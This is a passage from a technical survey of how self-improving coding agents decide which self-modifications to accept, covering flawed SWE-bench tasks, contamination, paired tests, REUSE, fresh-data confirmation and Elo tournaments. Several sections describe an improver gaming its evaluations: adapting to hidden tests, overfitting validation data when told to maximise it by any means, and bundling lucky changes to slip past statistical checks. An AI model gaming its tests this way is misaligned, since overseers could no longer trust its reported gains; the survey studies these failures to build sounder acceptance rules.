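DGM selects agents for how well they fix bugs or solve exercises, and relies on them to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a better coder will be better at improving itself, because an agent modifies itself by editing code.

In one experiment, the original agent wrote every modification while everything else stayed the same. The best agent then scored 39.0% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%, and 28.0% on the Polyglot selection tasks instead of 38.0%. The share of new agents that could still edit code fell from 51.3% to 32.5%. Later agents therefore seem to be better than the first one at improving agents, although the SWE-bench comparison uses only one run of each kind.

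This does not establish that the higher-scoring of two agents is the better improver. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, and proposes judging an agent by its descendants' scores. A mismatch is expected because a bug report describes a small change with a known right answer, whereas improving a harness also requires deciding what to build. In DGM, the o1 model decides what to build and the agent only implements it. The assumption that a higher-scoring agent is a better improver is therefore more plausible there than in a system whose agent also chooses its own improvements.

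### The audits of SWE-bench

All of this assumes that tasks marked as solved have correct solutions and tasks marked as failed have incorrect ones. SWE-bench Verified was meant to guarantee that. In 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three experts per task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in about 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks.

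In 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix need not share. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not requested in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the suite, and the true share of flawed tasks could be higher because nobody audited the other 362.

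OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a model had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. The bugs and their fixes are public, and model developers train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

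It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents then examined under a researcher's supervision, judging 200 broken. In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, task descriptions that were misleading or omitted requirements, and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this last fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

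### What a bad task does to the loop

A task that rejects correct solutions lowers every version's score about equally, so it may not change the ranking. But it makes a fixed threshold harder to reach. If 10 of 60 tasks are impossible, a version must solve 24 of the other 50, or 48%, to meet a 40% threshold.

The greater harm comes from how the improver uses failed tasks. Suppose the first agent solves 12 of the 50 sound tasks. It fails 48 tasks in all, and 10 of those, about a fifth, are impossible. A later version that solves 40 of the 50 fails only 20, and half of those are impossible. An improver that studies a randomly chosen failure each round will then spend about half its rounds on tasks that no honest improvement can solve. The impossible share of failures grows as the agent improves, which is probably also why OpenAI found so many flaws among the tasks that a strong model kept failing.

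The information shown to the improver affects what it learns from such a task. DGM showed o1 the hidden tests for the failed task and their results. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, an improver could change the agent to help it guess names. The instructions asked o1 for general improvements, and Zhang and colleagues report finding no sign of memorised test cases in the logs and modifications they read. But once an improver has read a task's tests, that task can only measure progress on the selection set.

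Tests that are too lenient have the opposite effect. If a partial fix passes, a version that stops at the first plausible patch scores as well as one that keeps looking for the underlying cause, and it costs less to run. A loop that also rewards low cost will then select the version that stops early.

A memorised task mostly measures whether the harness lets the model write down a fix it has memorised. Better editing tools help with that, but better diagnosis of bugs does not, so a loop that selects on memorised tasks may undervalue changes to diagnosis. The four tasks OpenAI gives as examples of recall are all among DGM's 200, but OpenAI tested newer models than DGM's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the overlap does not show that DGM's model had memorised the answers. Even if it had, the first and last agents used the same model, so memorisation could explain the rise from 20% to 50% only if the modifications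 helped the model use the memorised answers.

### When to replace the tasks

A benchmark suite can quickly become too easy. According to OpenAI, the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that self-improving systems need continuous evaluation because fixed benchmarks soon become outdated.

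Developers can watch for when the suite stops distinguishing between versions. In a suite of 60 tasks, recent versions might all solve the same 45 and all fail the same 10, so only the other five can show a difference. Developers should then check the 10 for broken tests and replace many of the 45 with harder tasks. They should also replace the selection set if scores on it keep rising while held-out scores stay flat. When they change the language model, they should check for contamination again, because the newer model may have been trained on the tasks. They can give it a task's name and a short hint and see whether it produces the original fix.

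New tasks are safest if they come from bugs reported after the model's training ended, or from experts who write them privately. OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with a password and taking care with canary strings, which are unique text that lets developers find benchmark files and leave them out of training data. Each new task also needs an audit before use, such as a check that its tests accept several different correct fixes and reject an incomplete one.

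Scores on the old and new tasks are not comparable, so the developers should test the incumbent and a few earlier versions on the new set before testing any candidate on it. Re-testing four versions on 60 new tasks would cost about $1,400 at DGM's prices. If the developers switch sets between runs, they also avoid an archive in which some agents were scored on the old tasks and others on the new ones.

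## Telling a real gain from a lucky score

The simplest acceptance rule keeps a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose two versions of the bug-fixing agent are equally good and get different results on 12 of 60 tasks. The candidate is equally likely to win or lose each of those 12, so it wins more than six of them 39% of the time. If the system re-runs both versions in every round, it would accept about 31 of 80 changes that bring no improvement.

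Some systems store the current version's old score instead of testing that version again. A version with a lucky score is then hard to replace, so false acceptances become rarer as the run goes on. But a better candidate with average luck may also lose to it.

### Three sources of false acceptance

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attributes false acceptances to three practices: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and using earlier results on the same tasks to propose new candidates.

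The highest score among many candidates exaggerates, on average, how good that candidate is, even if every test is fair. Suppose 80 versions each solve half of all tasks, and each takes a 60-task test. The sampling error of one score is about 6.5 points, and the highest of 80 independent scores is on average 2.4 sampling errors above the true rate. The top scorer would look about 15 points better than it is. This is an upper bound for a real run, because versions usually take the same 60 tasks, and an unusually easy or hard set shifts all their scores together. If 60% of the variance comes from task difficulty that affects all versions alike, and 40% from chance variation in the model's answers, the exaggeration falls to about 10 points.

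Testing over many rounds makes rare errors likely. A test that accepts a worthless change 5% of the time will accept four out of 80 such changes on average, and has a 98% chance of accepting at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 80 tests may err with a probability of 0.05/80, or about 0.06%. The correction also covers the choice among several candidates, since testing eight candidates a round means eight times as many tests.

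Correcting for the number of tests does not help when the improver learns from the tasks that will test its next candidate. Suppose an improver tries 160 small changes that have no effect on true performance. About one in six will by chance beat the incumbent by at least one standard error on a given test set, so the improver can combine about 25 such changes. If their effects are independent and add up, the combined lead is 25 times as large but its random variation is only five times as large, so the bundle leads by five standard errors. A worthless candidate designed without knowledge of the tasks would get a lead that large about once in 3.5 million tries, so the bundle would still look like a real gain after a correction for 160 tests.

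Sun and colleagues use a construction of this kind in one of their proofs. An improver can do much the same thing without planning to, because a loop that keeps every higher-scoring change also keeps those that scored higher by luck.

### PACE: a bet on every disagreement

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance test that can stop at any moment. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, so neither benefits from drawing easier ones. The system ignores tasks that both solve or both fail, since these don't favor either version. It starts a running total at 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 for each task that only the candidate solves and by 0.5 for each task that only the incumbent solves. It accepts the candidate as soon as the total reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

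The total behaves like the money of a gambler who bets half of it on the candidate each time. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the disagreements, so the average multiplier is at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 and the gambler cannot expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if a developer checks the result after every task and stops at the first good moment, which would break the guarantee of an ordinary test.

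Eight straight wins bring the total to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which passes the threshold of 20, while seven bring it only to 17.1. Ten wins and two losses give 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² = 14.4, so the candidate fails unless the losses came late enough that the total had already passed 20. An ordinary sign test would accept the candidate on those twelve results at the 5% level, because a fair coin gives ten or more heads in twelve tosses only 1.9% of the time. The test used here requires stronger evidence because it allows stopping early.

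If half the money is staked on each disagreement, the total shrinks in the long run unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of them. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the incumbent but will usually fail the test, and adding tasks would not help. With a smaller stake, the test would eventually detect the improvement, but it would take longer to confirm large gains.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The agent could change only its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. The main task was school mathematics, with 40 problems used to select changes and 120 others used to audit each accepted change.

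In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement, and ran the two bigger models five times each. Greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate with a higher score, made about three changes per run. The audit found that 42% of these changes brought no improvement with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 30% brought none with the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE made only the one right change in every run.

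The final results differed less. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that ZayxShawn does not claim a difference in the average. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations. However, a paired test on a fixed number of problems accepted the same single change, so these runs support paired comparison more than they support the betting scheme.

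In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied randomly between attempts. Over three runs per model, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit labeled 72% to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most about one change in three runs. The audit's labels are uncertain, because 120 problems are too few to reliably distinguish no gain from a gain of one or two points, but this could hardly explain why greedy acceptance kept at least 13 changes per run while PACE kept almost none.

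The guarantee covers each decision separately, so eighty worthless candidates could still produce four false acceptances on average. It also assumes that a candidate does not depend on the tasks that test it. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing the same 40 problems as an empirical question outside the theorem. A bundle of 25 changes that scored well by luck could well pass.

### REUSE: a budget for every possible history

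Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to cover all three sources of false acceptance while testing on the same tasks in every round. The improver has unlimited access to a separate set of development tasks. It receives only one result from the evaluation set, which is the candidate the system accepted, if any. It does not receive scores, logs or a list of solved tasks.

This restriction makes it possible to count the candidates the improver could propose. Suppose it proposes one candidate per round, with its development data and random choices fixed in advance. Round 2 then has only two possible candidates, one if the first candidate is accepted and one if it is rejected. The evaluation tasks affect only which of the two is proposed, so an ordinary test of either is valid. The developers can treat every candidate on every branch as a separate test and correct for all of them, although the real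 run follows just one branch.

Suppose the system has accepted p changes before round t and tests K candidates per round. There are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ histories of that kind, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. REUSE gives each comparison an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, for example 0.05. The first two factors spread the budget over the rounds and over the possible numbers of acceptances. The extra K covers the choice among the current candidates. In the experiments, half of δ pays for a sign test on the disagreements, and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the gain, which the developers keep for auditing.

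With many test cases, the smallest gain that the test reliably detects is about

Δ = √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of test cases and d is the share of them on which the two versions differ. Take α = 0.05, eight candidates per round, 2,000 cases and d = 0.1. In round 1, δ is 0.0016 and the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points. In round 200, after three acceptances, δ is about 10⁻¹⁷ and the smallest detectable gain is 6.3 points. The budget has shrunk by a factor of more than a hundred trillion, but the required gain has only slightly more than doubled, because the formula takes a logarithm and then a square root.

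Some of this strictness is unavoidable if the guarantee must hold against every possible improver. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of similar rules, a threshold that grows too slowly lets an improver force a false acceptance almost surely, even if the improver sees only the accept-or-reject decisions. The improver in the proof does this by collecting lucky changes and bundling them. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't directly cover every rule for pass/fail tasks.

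### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset about forest land. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model proposed changes to a machine-learning program that predicts whether a plot has one type of tree cover. They ran each rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation cases and 30 times with 10,000. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes per round. They used another 50,000 held-out cases to identify false acceptances and to measure the gains reported below, which are in percentage points.

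| Acceptance rule | Gain, 2,000 cases | Acceptances per run | False acceptances, 30 runs | Gain, 10,000 cases | Acceptances per run | False acceptances, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if higher than the incumbent | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Paired test at 5%, similar to PACE | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Paired test with Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
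| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With 2,000 cases, about 19% of the acceptances under the best-of-eight rule were false, compared with none under REUSE. Both rules still ended with practically the same gain, so most of the false acceptances must have done little harm, or later changes must have made up for them. The reused test set also overstated the best-of-eight rule's final gain by only 0.43 points.

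The Bonferroni rule also produced no false acceptances, even though its improver saw evaluation scores and the correction doesn't account for adaptation to them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about picking winners and testing repeatedly, but it provides little evidence that adaptation causes separate harm.

With 2,000 cases, REUSE did much better than the Bonferroni rule, probably because it uses more of its error budget early, when large improvements are still available. If all eight candidates are tested, REUSE's sign test permits an error of 0.0008 in round 1, while the Bonferroni rule permits 0.00003 in every round. REUSE becomes the stricter rule from round 7 on. It also applies a threshold on the development data, which may have screened out weak candidates before they reached the evaluation set.

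Covertype is also a favourable setting for any strict rule because a trained program can classify thousands of cases at almost no cost. Sun and colleagues have not yet tried REUSE on a coding agent, which needs minutes and several dollars for each case.

### REUSE on 60 tasks

Suppose the developers of the bug-fixing agent apply REUSE to a suite of 60 tasks, with α = 0.05 and one candidate per round. The formula for the smallest detectable gain is unreliable for so few tasks, but the sign test is easy to calculate exactly. The table shows how many extra bugs a candidate must fix to pass if it still fixes every bug that the incumbent fixes.

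| Round | Changes accepted so far | Extra bugs the candidate must fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 26 |
| 80 | 0 | 19 |
| 80 | 2 | 34 |
| 80 | 5 | 48 |

In round 1, a candidate needs eight wins without a loss, the same as under PACE. In round 80, after five acceptances, a candidate would have to fix 48 more bugs than the incumbent, which is impossible if the incumbent already fixes more than 12. On a suite of this size, REUSE would probably accept one or two large early improvements and then reject every later change.

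The formula also roughly estimates how many tasks the suite would need. If the versions get different results on 20% of tasks, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 800 tasks in round 1 and about 5,300 in round 80 after five acceptances. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price per task, running one version on 5,300 tasks would cost about $31,000.

The developers would also need a separate set of development tasks, because the improver would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed its improver the logs of failed benchmark tasks, information that REUSE withholds.

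### Fresh tasks for every confirmation

If each serious candidate faces tasks that nobody has used before, it cannot have adapted to them, and the developers no longer have to count possible histories. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build their acceptance rule on this. They replace the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with statistical evidence. A candidate first passes a cheap screening on development data. The system then freezes it, draws new test cases and compares it with the incumbent. The k-th such confirmation may err with probability

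αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)],

where δ is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. With δ = 0.05, the first confirmation gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. However long the run, the shares never add up to more than 5%. Failed confirmations use up their share as well.

The tenth confirmation is allowed a 0.045% chance of error. In round 10, with one candidate per round and three earlier acceptances, REUSE's sign test allows a chance about 3,400 times smaller. The difference comes from using fresh data, which is expensive for an agent. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues allow up to 1,024 paired comparisons per confirmation. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price, running both versions on 1,024 new bugs would cost about $12,000, not counting the work of finding the bugs.

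In that experiment, a program calculated integrals numerically, and each change altered how finely it divided the interval. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Screening on eight comparisons alone accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs, while the Statistical Gödel Machine never did. The Statistical Gödel Machine ended with 77.7% of the integrals solved, compared with 75.8% for screening alone, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. Using an ordinary 5% limit for each confirmation also let through no non-improving changes and took slightly fewer comparisons. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy requirement, screening alone made no errors either and reached the same result with a third of the comparisons.

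One image-recognition run produced both a real gain and a lucky score. The system trained an image classifier and tried different learning rates, which set how strongly each training step changes the model. The first candidate was right on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws where the incumbent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the incumbent was right, so the system accepted it. The next candidate led by 0.43 points on the development data, but it won 401 draws and lost 405 in the confirmation, so the system rejected it. On a separate held-out set, the first candidate gained 12.0 points and the second gained 0.04.

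*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts this gate to changes in an agent's harness. The system runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with matching random seeds and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a correction in case the new harness changes the situations the agent meets. It accepts the change if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss, and records the decision and the budget used in a certificate. "Anytime-valid" means the bound stays correct however often the system checks it, as in PACE.

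Each statistical tool is proven valid on its own, but Sengupta leaves open whether the tools remain valid together when the agent proposes its own changes and so alters its own data. The trials on 52 SWE-bench tasks do not help answer this, because Sengupta left out the harness gate to save time. The agent's other mechanisms raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, each in a single run.

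### A cap on what the agent can become

A self-modifying agent might also become flexible enough to fit whatever data it learns from. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can enlarge the family of predictors they choose from. The paper measures a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. In one example, an agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that seems useful. A polynomial of degree 999 can reproduce any labelling of 1,000 points, including a random one, so a perfect fit to 1,000 training examples would be no evidence that the agent had learned anything.

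Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it meets both conditions:

validation error of the candidate ≤ validation error of the incumbent − τ, and capacity ≤ K(m).

The validation error is measured on data the agent did not train on, τ is a safety margin, and the cap K(m) depends on the number m of training examples. The margin works because, if every measured error is within ε of the true error, a measured drop of more than 2ε must reflect a real improvement. The cap is needed because a richer family requires more data before its measured errors are reliable. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent can keep a general guarantee of learning from finite data only if all the versions it can reach, taken together, stay within a fixed capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because many small families can together fit anything.

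The rule is hard to apply to a coding agent because nobody knows the capacity of a harness wrapped around a language model. A limit on the length of the agent's code would be a crude substitute. If the code could be any 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, a worst-case calculation that counts every possible text would require about 1.1 million tasks to keep all the scores within 5 points of their true values. Almost none of those texts is a program that an improver would write, so a useful bound has to account for how improvers behave.

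### How much harm reuse does in practice

Worst-case results about reused test data predate today's agents. Sun and colleagues point to two methods from 2015 that protect against an analyst who adapts to every answer. The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, limits what the answers reveal so that researchers can put many questions to one held-out set, each based on earlier answers. The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, does something similar for competition leaderboards by releasing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far.

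Reusing a test set seems to do less damage in ordinary research. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that improvements on heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks have largely carried over to new test sets. They suggest this is because successful strategies can usually be described briefly. A short recipe, such as a familiar type of model with two or three unusual settings, has little room to encode the quirks of a test set, however many scores the researcher saw while developing it.

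In one experiment, agents built on Claude Opus developed models on eight datasets. For each model, the agent received either the full score or one bit of feedback indicating whether the model beat the best so far. One bit worked as well as the full score or better. In another experiment, a fresh agent received a description of the best strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and could not see the validation data. It largely reproduced the original performance. One strategy for training a language model had about 30 non-default settings, and its performance held up when the description was shortened to 16 tokens but not to 8.

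The agents could also overfit badly. Bertran and colleagues gave some of them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The extra validation gain disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the strategy from a short description.

An improver may need very little feedback from the evaluation set, which is encouraging for developers. But the one-bit method can still accept a change that isn't a real gain, because it counts any rise in the score as an improvement. It limits how far an accepted score can be from the true one, and that limit is much looser on a small test. For runs of up to 50 attempts and seven improvements with 5,000 validation examples, Bertran and colleagues calculate a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at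 the seventh. With 60 tasks, the same formula gives 22 and 43 points.

All eight datasets had at least 5,000 validation examples, so the reassuring results may not apply to agents evaluated on 60 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks did not carry over to other benchmarks, perhaps partly because of overfitting. Its improver also reads the hidden tests of a failed task, which give it far more than one bit of information.

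### What strict rules miss

A strict rule also rejects some real improvements, most often small ones. When ZayxShawn planted a milder harmful instruction in the prompt, it lowered the score by 18 points, and PACE recovered 14 of them. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful.

In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons passes their test 29% of the time under a 5% error limit, with at most 512 comparisons. Under the stricter limit that the Statistical Gödel Machine sets for its tenth confirmation, the same candidate passes only 4.6% of the time. No test under that stricter limit could pass it more than 14.6% of the time with the same number of comparisons.

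In simulations, the Statistical Gödel Machine made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% for a rule that set a separate 5% limit on each confirmation. But it ended with worse agents and needed more comparisons in all four settings. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect, so avoiding them brought little benefit. Such changes can still do harm later if they make the code longer or harder to modify, but the simulations did not include that harm.

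Whether a strict rule works better than a lenient one depends on how harmful the bad changes are. Suppose an improver proposes 100 changes, of which 10 add 3 points, 60 do nothing and 30 subtract 2 points. A lenient rule that accepts 60% of the good changes and 20% of the harmful ones gains 18 points and loses 12, a net gain of 6. A strict rule that accepts 10% of the good changes and none of the harmful ones gains only 3. If each harmful change subtracted 4 points instead of 2, the lenient rule would lose 6 points overall and the strict one would still gain 3. In practice, developers rarely know these numbers in advance. A strict rule makes most sense where a bad change could do serious damage or would be hard to undo.

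Developers with a small suite could use a lenient rule for accepting changes while searching, and confirm the combined result only occasionally, on fresh tasks. Ten changes worth 1 point each are almost impossible to detect one at a time, but together they may be worth 10 points. If the final version differs from the starting version on ten times as many tasks as a single change would affect, confirming the whole bundle takes about a tenth as many tasks as confirming one change. But a useless or slightly harmful change can be accepted along with the good ones, as the useless guard was in *Phantom Guardrails*. Before building on the bundle, the developers could remove its most suspicious parts one at a time and check that the score does not fall.

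## Ranking versions by tournament

Statistical acceptance rules need a result for each version on each task, which some kinds of work don't provide. A chess program shows its strength only in games against other players. A research proposal has no answer key, but a reader can often say which of two proposals is better. Other tasks have a score, but equal gains can mean very different things. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. Raising the score from 1 to 2 is trivial, while AlphaEvolve set a record by raising it from 2.634 to 2.635. The record would barely change an average of raw scores, but it would count as a win in a head-to-head comparison.

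Comparisons can also combine measures that have no common unit. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, had automated research systems improve a small language model on nine targets, such as its size, training time and memory use. They rated the systems by which one got the better result on each target. The drawback is that every win counts the same, whatever the margin. In the runs with Claude Opus 5, a simple sequential search earned one win over the top-rated system for using 1 KiB of memory per request against 58 KiB, and also one win for a training time of 210 seconds against 240.

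### From wins to ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a rating R. When A plays B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player 400 points ahead should win ten games for every loss. After the game, A's new rating is

R_A + K × (S − E),

where S is the actual score and K determines how far one result can move the rating.

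Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both start at 1500, with K = 32. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so if the candidate wins, it gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and rises to 1516, while the incumbent falls to 1484. In a rematch, the candidate's expected score is 0.546, so a second win would add only 14.5 points and a loss would subtract 17.5. If it loses, each version has won once, but the incumbent is at 1501.5 and the candidate at 1498.5 because the second game changed the ratings slightly more than the first.

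The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the ratings at once to the complete list of results, so the order of the games has no effect. The fitted ratings are the ones that make those results most probable, and they make every player's expected number of wins equal the actual number. The fit determines only the differences between ratings, so the developers have to set one rating by hand. For the same reason, as Liu and colleagues point out, ratings from separate fits are not comparable.

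A rating difference expresses a win rate on a different scale. A version that wins 55% of its games is 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) = 35 points stronger than its opponent. Confirming such a small lead takes a long match. After 400 games between equal players, the sampling error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 55% is two sampling errors above 50%. The true lead could still be anything from about 1 to 70 points. A candidate whose true win rate is 55% has only about an even chance of scoring at least 55% in 400 games. It would need nearly 800 games for an 80% chance of a significant result.

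### The 55% gate in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017), used 400-game matches to decide whether to accept a new version of its neural network. The program learned Go by playing against itself, and training kept changing the network's weights. At each checkpoint, the new network played the best one so far, and it took over producing training games only if it won more than 55% of the match.

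A new network no stronger than the old one passes this gate about 2% of the time. One with a true win rate of 52% passes about 11% of the time, so small improvements usually have to accumulate before a new network passes.

AlphaZero, the successor that Silver and colleagues presented in 2018, had no gate. It kept a single network, updated it continuously and always played with the latest version. It won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. This doesn't measure the effect of the gate, because the two programs differed in other ways too, but it shows that self-play learning can produce a strong player without one. This may be because each training step changes the network only slightly, and training on later games can correct a bad step. Rewriting an agent's code can do much more damage at once, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's many broken agents showed.

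### Elo ratings for agents that never meet

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) uses Elo ratings to choose between agents that solve ordinary tasks. In each round, three agents attempt the same 20 tasks, drawn at random from a training pool, and the agent with the higher score wins each pairing. An earlier paper, also called *RoboPhD* (Borthwick and Ash, 2026), gives an example in which the agents score 65%, 62% and 62%. The first agent beats the other two, which draw with each other. If all three start at 1500, the winner rises to about 1531 and the others fall to about 1484.

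The winner of each round competes in the next against two others: a new agent, which a language model writes after studying the results, and one picked at random from the two highest-rated remaining agents. Ratings carry over between rounds, so an agent created in round 15 can join a ranking that began in round 1. All three agents get the same tasks because, as Borthwick and Ash report, accuracy can range from 60% to 80% depending on the tasks.

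RoboPhD uses every evaluation both to rank the agents and to give the improver feedback on what went wrong. With a budget of 1,500 evaluations, it completes about 21 rounds. GEPA, a rival method, uses 100 to 200 evaluations to validate each promising candidate, so it validates only 7 to 13 of them. RoboPhD beat GEPA on three of four benchmarks, and on the same three it beat an adaptation of Autoresearch, which keeps a change if the validation score improves. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, RoboPhD raised accuracy on held-out tasks from 27.8% to 65.8%, compared with 58.5% for GEPA and 54.2% for Autoresearch.

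Elo may have contributed little to this. Borthwick and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which the champion meets one challenger per round and stays champion after a tie.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Three agents with Elo | Champion against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzles | 27.8% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| Cloud scheduling (negative cost, higher is better) | −96.5 | −90.7 | −88.7 |
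| Database queries | 52.2% | 64.5% | 62.1% |
| Questions on financial documents | 17.7% | 50.4% | 47.9% |

Each version wins twice, and on the three benchmarks scored in percent, the gaps are small enough to be sampling error. Borthwick and colleagues lean towards the Elo version but call the competition close. They suggest that much of the advantage over Autoresearch comes from features both versions share, such as one that lets the improver test a new agent on earlier tasks and revise it before it competes.

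### Six hundred tasks and three similar agents

Borthwick and colleagues support their choice of Elo with a simulation. Three agents have true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, and each attempts 600 tasks divided into rounds.

| Rounds × tasks per round | Best agent ranked first, "single-elimination" | Best agent ranked first, Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 60 | 36.4% | 52.2% |
| 20 × 30 | 32.7% | 49.5% |
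| 30 × 20 | 30.5% | 47.0% |
| 60 × 10 | 26.7% | 43.7% |

They conclude that Elo compensates for short rounds by accumulating information across them. But the comparison is uneven, because the Elo figure uses all the rounds, while the single-elimination figure is the chance that the best agent wins one round outright, with ties counted as failures. Counting ties this way can make single elimination appear worse than picking one of the three agents at random. If ties were broken by lot, the best agent would win a 20-task round about 37% of the time.

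Adding up each agent's 600 results and picking the highest total is a fairer alternative. This finds the best agent about 56% of the time, more often than Elo does in any row of the table. Elo loses information because it uses who won each round but not by how much, and because it gives older rounds less and less weight. If all versions have attempted the same tasks and each task has a score, there is no reason to convert the scores into wins.

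Elo is more useful when versions take different tasks, as they do in an actual RoboPhD run. An agent that joined late may have drawn easier tasks, which would inflate its raw average but not its results against opponents on the same tasks. Developers could keep more of the information by averaging the agent's margins against those opponents, but they would still have to adjust for how strong the opponents were.

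### Tournaments with a language model as referee

Tournaments are most attractive when nobody can write a scoring function. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model, proposes hypotheses for a scientist's research goal and ranks them by tournament. It does not rewrite its own code, but it faces the same problem of choosing without known correct answers. In the tournament, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. A language model then compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate of several turns for the top-ranked ones and a single comparison for the rest. Later proposals build on the winners.

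Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. They also asked experts to compare outputs on 11 research goals, and on average the experts preferred the system's output to that of other models.

Neither check quite establishes that the tournament can rank new hypotheses. A referee may recognise a correct answer to an exam question but be unable to judge which of two untested ideas will work. The experts' preference is evidence for the system as a whole, but does not show they would have ranked its individual hypotheses in the same order as the tournament.

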